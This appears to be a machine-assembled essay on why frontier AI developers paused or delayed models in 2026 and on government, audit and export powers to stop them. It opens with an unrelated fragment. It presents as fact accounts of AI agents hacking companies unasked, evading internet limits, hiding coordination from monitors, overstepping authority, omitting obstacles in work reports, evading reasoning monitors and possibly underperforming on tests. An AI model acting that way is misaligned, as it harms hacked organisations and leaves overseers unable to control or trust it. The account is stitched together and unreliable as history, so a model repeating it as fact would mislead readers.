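In October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the restriction after lobbying by Narayan. He announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. But Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

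## What stopped or delayed AI models in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training some models, limited their own staff's use of one, and postponed or cancelled several releases. They mostly cited their own tests and incidents involving their models. They had published rules about when they would stop, but those rules explain little of what happened.

### What developers had promised

A safety framework is supposed to specify in advance when a developer will stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists separate clauses for halting release and halting development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

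Suppose a developer's tests show that a model can break into one company network in five. A strict framework might then require safeguards that block 999 of every 1,000 attempts to misuse the model this way. If the safeguards block only 950, the developer would have to stop until they improve. Outsiders could check such a promise because it gives two numbers and a consequence.

Few real promises are so clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%,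 so most of them could have done much better without inventing anything.

The frameworks were particularly vague about pausing. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for such major decisions and did not make clear who had the final say. California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, but a commitment only to consider an action seems hard to violate.

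Stelling and colleagues also noticed that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. In February 2026 Anthropic made its commitment to pause development depend on competitors too. It had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may rarely have a large enough lead for the new commitment to apply.

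### The main stops

| What stopped | For how long | What set it off | Who found the problem | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of Claude Mythos | February to June | The model's skill at hacking | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Some training of OpenAI models meant for release | Two weeks, announced in August | The Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced in August | Probably break-ins during its own tests | Anthropic | Anthropic |
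| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, and other work in which they used tools | From late September; over by 17 November | Agents evading internet limits or probing government sites | OpenAI, possibly with others | OpenAI |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 followed about seven weeks later | Overstepping its authority and reporting its work poorly | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| General release of new Anthropic models | Until its filters improve | Filters against misuse were too weak | Anthropic | Anthropic |
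| Full internal use of an Anthropic model | Not announced | Testing and monitoring were unfinished | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| First stage of training for Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, to January | No incident, according to Anthropic | Nobody | Anthropic |

The companies chose what to announce, so the table probably leaves out shorter stops and embarrassing ones.

### The Hugging Face incident

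In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents that were being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

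OpenAI's own monitoring had missed an important warning sign. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company had been training models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and it discovered this only after the break-in.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen security, isolation and monitoring. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reports that OpenAI also said it would slow down again if it could not guarantee enough control. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

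OpenAI also built a test that recreated the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 48% of trials. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, never did so, even without its usual safeguards, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and GPT-6 Astra was good at recognising when someone was testing it.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and also stopped other work in which those models used tools. News agencies reported different causes, both of which may have contributed. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the pause to an agent that had evaded its internet restrictions on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*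 (Associated Press, 2026) linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. This makes another break-in less likely during training, but it doesn't make the models less inclined to attempt one. Customers will also want models that can use the internet.

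### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September it said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. KTVU attributes these concerns to the company's own researchers.

An agent that exceeds its authority might delete files it was only supposed to read. If it also gives a misleading account of its work, the user may not find out until much later, so the two faults are worse together than separately.

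OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Its system card, as quoted by thezvi, says that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A similar problem was one of OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be a clear improvement on the withheld model, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

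OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 had become easier to talk out of its safety rules. The company changed which risky requests the model would refuse, which thezvi says partly solved the problem. The model was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that had reached its framework's "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. In response, OpenAI increased monitoring and tightened controls, and released the model. GPT-6.1, by contrast, had stayed unreleased because of how it behaved.

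### Training, internal use and release

A company can stop training a model, stop its own staff from using it, or withhold it from the public, and each choice reduces a different danger.

In the spring Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, mainly because of its hacking ability. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* notes that the company released Fable, a version with safeguards, two months later. Amodei says the delay began in February, before the public had heard of the model, and that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead because of it.

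But a withheld model can still do harm from inside the company. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so postponing a launch would not have prevented the incident. Anthropic told Axios in November that keeping a system inside the company did not eliminate its risks, according to Exame (2026).

Limiting internal use addresses this danger more directly. In November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while the company continued testing and improved its monitoring. Staff could still use the model in limited ways. Such limits burden a company whose own work depends on its newest models.

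Stopping training at least delays a more capable model, but the company can keep using the models it already has. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in August Anthropic paused some of the riskier environments in which its models practised tasks, along with outside tests of their hacking skills. It continued to train models in other ways.

News reports sometimes confuse these decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, links the six-week delay announced on 30 November to a model's release. Scripps News and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describe a delay in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model. Their accounts are more convincing because Amodei gave dates for the training delay. Anthropic decided separately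 to hold back general release, and planned to lift that hold once its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, had improved.

### Did outsiders cause any of the stops?

The table suggests that internal tests and incidents caused nearly all the stops. The strongest evidence against this is that Hugging Face, the victim, detected the break-in before OpenAI publicly connected it with its models, and OpenAI's August pause followed. However, Hugging Face was protecting its own computers, not assessing the models.

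Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had shown Claude hacking into three organisations. The timing suggests that what had happened at OpenAI prompted the review, although Anthropic carried it out itself.

An inquiry by the Wall Street Journal prompted Google to reveal in September that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May. KTVU's list of the year's incidents does not link this disclosure to a pause.

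OpenAI announced its August pause before the evaluator METR published its investigation of the break-in, so the report cannot have caused the pause. However, METR's staff had been on site earlier and may have commented privately. Transluce, another evaluator, wrote on 28 September that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It did not confidently attribute that attempt to OpenAI, but it had already traced similar activity to the company. OpenAI had announced its second pause a few days before that post, but Transluce's earlier work might have influenced the decision, particularly if the Associated Press was right about the cause.

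METR may have had more influence on Anthropic. In September, Amodei cited its investigation when explaining why he now wanted the industry to slow down. A few weeks before Anthropic announced its training delay, METR reported that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The report could have prompted the delay only if it reached Anthropic's leaders well before the November essay.

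Evaluators also failed to stop GPT-6.2. OpenAI's own tests found little progress since GPT-6 Astra in biological skills useful for making a weapon, but Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model scored lower because it recognised it was being tested, but leaves open whether this was deliberate. OpenAI kept the existing biological risk rating when it released the model. Outside tests can also go wrong. Meta said that its Muse model hacked another company because a testing firm, Irregular, had set up an exercise incorrectly and let the model reach the internet.

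**Employees.** By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Of these, 267 signed anonymously, according to a saved list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei used the same phrase for his proposal in September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him and called it "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Employees can threaten to leave and are expensive to replace, so their views probably mattered. They also ran many of the internal tests, so it is hard to separate the effects of their pressure from those of their findings.

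**Governments.** The White House may have caused a stop that the table leaves out. In a timeline of Anthropic's first half of 2026, The Next Web wrote that the company had released its withheld model, filed to sell shares and "watched the White House shut it all down." That account is too brief to establish what was stopped or why, and Anthropic released newer models in September and November. If the White House did halt a model, the companies did not make every decision to stop or delay one.

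The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the claim. Outsiders discovered at least one of the problems that led to a stop and influenced how executives thought about the others, but no published assessment clearly caused a stop. Companies may also prefer to credit their own tests, because this makes them look careful rather than forced to act.

### Why the companies slowed down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

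He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and he thought that slowing down to gain even an extra year or two of study before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. His plan began with evaluators inside each company. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on standards and limits, and finally seek agreements with countries such as China.

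*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out proposals for a law and describes what Anthropic was already doing. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company delayed its next model and was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. It had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was not good enough by January.

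He still rejected a full stop because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits were large, and he thought safe development was possible. He said Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could develop AI safely. He considered six weeks substantial in an industry where American companies were usually only 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Competition also seems to explain the gap between Anthropic's voluntary rules and the ones Amodei wants for everyone. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments and did not make them permanent.

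OpenAI has said less about why it did not pause for longer. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on 22 November for limiting the most powerful systems until people could reliably control them. Employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public, Exame reports. Neither company had committed to withholding them. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and a long pause would presumably have made that harder.

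### Too short, or unnecessary

Six weeks is about 12% of a year, the shorter period that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, it could stop completely for six weeks and still make about 1.8 years' progress at the old speed in the next 12 months (2 × 46/52). Anthropic is delaying only one stage of one model. Amodei would probably answer that no single company can provide the extra year or two, which is why he wants a law.

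thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the best current safety practices "woefully inadequate." He objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would find out if it could not. The promise to stop in that case is worth little unless the company can recognise the moment when it should.

Others care more about who controls a pause than how long it lasts. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, and did not think slowing down was the point. Both comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

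Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can confirm when training starts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November, so customers hardly noticed a slowdown. The blog accepts that Anthropic delayed something, reasoning that lying to investors about it would be legally risky.

Investors do not seem to have minded Anthropic's November essay. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, though some funds had to buy them because an index provider was adding the company. The rise fits the suspicion that warnings about AI are good advertising for the companies that make it. Stratechery expressed some sympathy with that view, but also described Fable as very impressive.

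President Trump rejected a slowdown outright in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times also opposed Amodei's plan, calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

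## Whether the historical conditions hold for frontier AI

President Trump opposed a slowdown, but in June 2026 his Commerce Department used a letter about exports to take two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks. Governments can therefore stop a frontier model in some circumstances. Most of the other conditions that helped past assessments change decisions hold only partly for frontier AI.

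### Who can stop a model

The yearly vote on public money gave opponents of a programme an easy way to stop it. The House could end the Super Collider, for example, just by refusing to fund it. Stopping an AI model by law would require a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Several narrower powers partly make up for the lack of a yearly funding vote.

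| Source of power | Who may act | On what finding | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the Act, or serious concern about large-scale harm | Questions to developers |
| American export law | Commerce Department | A threat to national security from foreign access | Two models offline for 19 days |
| Executive order of June 2026 | National Security Agency, but only to classify a model | Hacking ability above a secret threshold | No power to stop a model |
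| Illinois audit law | An auditor hired by the developer | Failure to comply with the law | No known stop |
| California's laws | The state, through fines | A breach of the developer's own framework | No known stop |
| White House accord | The developer's own directors | Reports from internal teams and an outside auditor | No known stop |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

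The Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and the Office can then evaluate the model. Garwin's panel on the supersonic airliner had no such route to decision-makers.

So far the Commission has publicly done little more than ask questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first formal requests to 29 August and reports that one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

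An open letter that Uuk summarises urged European leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. The signers also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted officials to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, which should help with such checks.

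But the Commission can remove a model only from the European market. An American developer could lose many customers there and keep training the model and using it internally.

On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign an executive order that would have let AI developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch. The draft ruled out compulsory licensing, but Trump still cancelled the ceremony, saying that the order "could have been a blocker". *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening.

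Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The main change shortened the period of government access to up to 30 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can still decline to share a qualifying model. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order expressly prohibits reading it as authority for compulsory licences.

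**Export controls.** Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. It relied on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*).

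Anthropic believed that officials were reacting to a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers" (quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?*).

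Company officials went to Washington, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June after evaluating the risks. Fable 5 began returning to the public the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only to vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

This is the clearest case of a government stopping a frontier model over a technical finding. It shows that officials can act within days, without a new law. However, if Anthropic's account is right, they acted on a fairly weak finding that the public had little means of judging. Export law also deals with foreigners' access to a technology, so it suits a model that foreign hackers might misuse much better than one that misbehaves on its developer's own computers.

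Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its law, as Charnock and colleagues note. The law also requires developers to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could report that a company had not published this, though a company with a complete but weak plan might pass.

California passed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). This should make it harder for developers to hire unqualified auditors. The state's existing penalty for breaking a safety framework is at most $1 million, which would matter little to a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

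**The White House accord.** On 29 September executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with Trump. They promised to control what their models could do, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an independent auditor. A committee of independent directors would receive the reports and could press for a halt. But the accord is voluntary, and says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time".

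Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials due to report on AI's risks by early February 2027. Nothing released by early October gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

The accord's signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This may be legally risky, because private plaintiffs have already sued the companies under antitrust law for allegedly coordinating to slow down. If such suits succeed, a company could find it legally safer to continue alone than to stop with its competitors. Congress could remove that risk, and it is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that covers internal risk management and outside evaluation.

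### What assessors can see

Auditors' access has improved since 2025, but in most places it still depends on the developer's consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The best practice in January 2026 reached only the first level, and Brundage and colleagues thought the top two were not yet feasible.

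Some evaluators have since worked inside developers, but Apollo's dispute with OpenAI shows that they may still see only a small part of what happens there. The European Commission can compel a developer to produce documents, which none of the private evaluators can do.

William Shurcliff could warn people about sonic booms years before the aircraft would fly, without inside access. Outsiders can also see some of the harm from AI without a developer's help. Hugging Face, for example, noticed intruders in its own systems without inside access to OpenAI. But it noticed them after the attack had begun, and nobody can work out in advance from a model's published specifications whether it will deceive its developer.

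### Who publishes and who decides

In the United States, most evaluators who publish findings about AI cannot stop a model, and the officials who might stop one keep much of their evidence secret. The Belfer Center's count suggests that publication alone often has little effect.

The government's test of hacking ability is classified. Görgen objects that the intelligence agencies' evaluations are also exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also been uneasy about publicity. It announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, then removed the details from its website within days.

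This resembles the early missile defence debate, in which presidents heard the objections privately but senators did not hear them. Secrecy is better justified now because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power company would help other attackers. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which directors, and sometimes regulators, receive the whole report while the public gets a redacted version. Adverse findings would then at least reach people with some authority.

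### Why safety is harder to check than noise

Garwin could compare the airliner's noise with a limit because engineers had agreed on a unit, a place to measure and a maximum for new subsonic jets. Boeing and its critics would have got much the same reading from a microphone beside the runway, and measuring the noise would not have made the engines quieter.

Frontier AI has no agreed numerical limit that separates a safe model from an unsafe one. Evaluators can count how often a model helps with dangerous requests, but the result depends on which requests they think of, what tools the model has and how hard they try to get it to help.

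Measuring even a simple failure rate takes more testing than people might expect. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 test tasks, evaluators can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about three tasks in 1,000. If customers give it ten million similar tasks a day, it could still misbehave about 30,000 times daily.

The result is much weaker if the model can recognise a test. Suppose it recognises 900 of the 1,000 tasks as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 tasks show how it behaves in ordinary use, and 100 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, ten times the earlier figure. Evaluators usually do not know how many tests the model recognised, so they cannot simply correct for this. Reading its written reasoning helps, but a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

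Volkswagen exploited a similar weakness in emissions tests. Its software detected laboratory tests and reduced the car's pollution during them, while on the road some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving. They had a legal limit, a reliable instrument and the freedom to drive the car wherever they liked. AI evaluators often have no equivalent of any of these. A model may also learn to recognise tests without any engineer intending it.

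If a model knows it is being tested, that weakens an adverse finding less than a favourable one. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the exercise. A developer may argue that the model treated the test as a game and would behave better in reality, but the break-ins of 2026 make this argument less persuasive.

Some narrower claims are much easier to check. An evaluator with access to the logs can tell whether a monitor covered every agent, or whether staff investigated its warnings. But a company can have excellent controls and still build a model too capable for them, so checking the controls does not show whether the model is safe.

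### Allies with different aims

This condition has become easier to meet. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and voter surveys suggest that worries about AI and data centres contributed. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" want the American government to help build the ability to slow automated AI research. Some members of Congress want more scrutiny for national security reasons. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to see advanced models early.

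Voters who object to data centres may be less reliable allies than they seem. Nixon weakened local opposition to missile defence by moving the sites away from cities. A developer could similarly satisfy some opponents by building its data centre in another county, without changing the models it trains there.

Critics of the Clinch River reactor disagreed about nuclear power but could all vote against the same appropriation. Critics of AI have no equivalent vote, and those who want cheaper electricity may support quite different laws from those who fear a loss of control over AI.

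Developers have powerful allies too. An order that officials had negotiated for weeks was cancelled within hours of the telephone calls in May. The order returned in June, which suggests that this influence has limits, but the government's access had shrunk by two-thirds.

### China and Concorde

This condition mostly fails because the argument from foreign rivalry remains strong. When Trump cancelled the May signing, he said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and added that he did not want to endanger that lead. Supporters of the American supersonic airliner made a similar argument about Concorde.

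The comparison between Concorde and Chinese AI is weak in other respects. Concorde could hurt the United States mainly by taking sales from Boeing, and by 1969 American officials doubted that it would sell. Chinese AI models already work, and a hostile government could use them to attack American computers. The United States could not keep those models out the way it kept supersonic airliners from flying over its territory.

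AI also poses a danger that a country cannot avoid by winning the race. A sonic boom disturbs people under the flight path, but a group of AI agents that nobody can control might attack computers in both competing countries, whichever one built it. The leading country might face the danger first.

Rivalry can also be a reason to stop a model. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 because foreigners might gain access to it. Concern about foreign competitors may therefore give governments a reason to restrict who uses a model while making them reluctant to slow its development.

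The 1972 missile treaty, which limited both the United States and the Soviet Union, may be a more useful comparison than Concorde. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a partly similar proposal that the United States use its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants tighter controls on chips, partly because a larger American lead would give more time to manage the risks. China may see those controls as a reason not to cooperate.

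Verification would be difficult. Satellite photographs could show large radars and missile sites, but they cannot show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. The Institute for Progress therefore recommends researching verification and building a fully verifiable data centre.

Some scholars think people exaggerate how hard it is to hold a technology back. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace pointed out that societies have often restrained technologies with large apparent benefits, including nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering. Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (2022), also argued that such restraint has been more common than people assume. Their examples are good evidence against the claim that every valuable technology is inevitable.

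Limits on genetically modified food are weaker evidence that rivals will stop a technology with military uses. A country that limits genetically modified food may lose money, but it does not usually fear attack from a neighbour that grows it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

### Early for a model, late for the industry

How early critics can act depends on what they want to stop. Developers release new models every few months, so a decision about a single model can come early and cost fairly little. However, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was already available to hundreds of millions of people when the government intervened. Slowing the whole industry may be much harder, because companies have committed huge sums on the assumption that AI will keep improving. According to News Anyway, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX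 $1.25 billion a month.

AI data centres are as expensive as the projects Collingridge distrusted, but their chips can be used for more than one kind of work. The Institute for Progress suggests moving computing power and staff from the riskiest research to safety research or to wider use of existing models. A half-built Super Collider had no comparable alternative use, so an AI developer might lose less by changing course than one would expect from its spending.

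But assessment can easily be too slow. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change a model or the software around it. The Institute for Progress estimates that the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, that length would more than triple between two annual audits in Illinois (2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3). Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have since estimated a doubling time of about four months, which would make the increase eightfold.

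### Would better audits be enough?

Brundage and colleagues make perhaps the best case for auditing. Much of the important information about a model is confidential for good reasons, and outsiders would need expert help to interpret it. Companies already show similar secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Independent AI auditors could examine this information on similar terms and publish conclusions that customers, insurers and governments could rely on. If the law also required companies to respond to serious findings, as the Belfer researchers suggest, a company could no longer quietly ignore them.

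Financial auditing is an imperfect model. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and failed to stop the accounting fraud that destroyed both firms. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want rules that require auditors to disclose their financial ties and prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

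These measures would help, but an auditor also needs a standard to judge the results against. An audit might confirm that a filter blocks 95% of attempts to misuse a model, as the developer claims. Whether 95% is enough depends on how much harm the other 5% could do and how much risk people will accept. A legislature or regulator would have to set that standard. Without it, an accurate audit could make a dangerous model look properly approved.

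### Who should have to prove what

Some critics think that third-party evaluation wrongly assumes a developer may build and release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. The people who try to show this depend on the developer for access. Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and these critics see that disagreement as a good reason to make the developer prove that its work is safe. They also fear that evaluations take money and attention that could go to campaigning for binding laws.

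Suppose regulators review 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. The available tests can prove that five of these ten are dangerous and that 50 of the other 90 are safe. That leaves 45 uncertain models, including five dangerous ones.

If outsiders have to prove danger, companies release 95 models, including five dangerous ones that the tests missed. If developers have to prove safety, they release only 50 models on the same evidence, all of them safe, and withhold another 40 safe ones. The better rule depends on how much harm one of the five dangerous models would cause and how much people would lose without the 40 safe ones.

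The critics' argument is strongest when the harm could be enormous or permanent. The main reply is that nobody can currently prove a frontier model is safe, so applying their rule strictly would amount to a ban. Some critics would accept a ban. Others who want safer AI think that a ban is unlikely to become law and that evaluators are building the skills any future regulator would need.

American drug law shows that the burden of proof can shift gradually. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety, but they could generally sell a new drug unless the government objected within a fixed period. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, Congress required manufacturers to prove that each new drug worked and to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration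 (FDA) before selling it.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not need the Commission's approval before each release. If the Commission wants to remove a model from the market, it has to make the case itself.

### The danger of a gatekeeper

Other people worry more about the regulator than about the developers. A government that can block every release can cut a company off from most of its revenue, so it can demand almost anything in return for approval. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) gives China as an example. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet companies to register their algorithms. It added security assessments for public AI services in 2023, and regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety.

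The American government has already given companies some reason to worry. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term it normally uses for firms connected to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the label. The export order came about three months after the label. No public proof connects the two, but officials had an obvious opportunity to punish a company they were fighting in court. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that government influence over early access could lead to "weaponization" of this kind.

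Anthropic lost access to its own market even though there was no dedicated AI regulator. Refusing to create one does not remove the government's power, and may leave it in less accountable hands. Görgen points out that the FDA consults the public on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. A similar AI agency could still be slow or political, but a company would have a better chance of showing that a decision was unfair.

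Loesel prefers voluntary tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few weeks before release. These avoid most of the political danger, but if the tests go badly and the developer still wants to release the model, the government can only try to persuade it not to.

The Institute for Progress takes a middle position. It shares the fear that politicians or leading companies could misuse a regulator, and it does not want to delay new medicines or other benefits without good reason. It wants the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be severely dangerous, and to encourage developers to move resources elsewhere if they reach that point. Developers could continue all work below that threshold.

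This would reduce the losses from restraint if the danger turned out to be small. It would also require people with different interests to agree on a threshold for something they cannot yet measure well. They may not have long, since in a simple METR forecast that the Institute cites, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.
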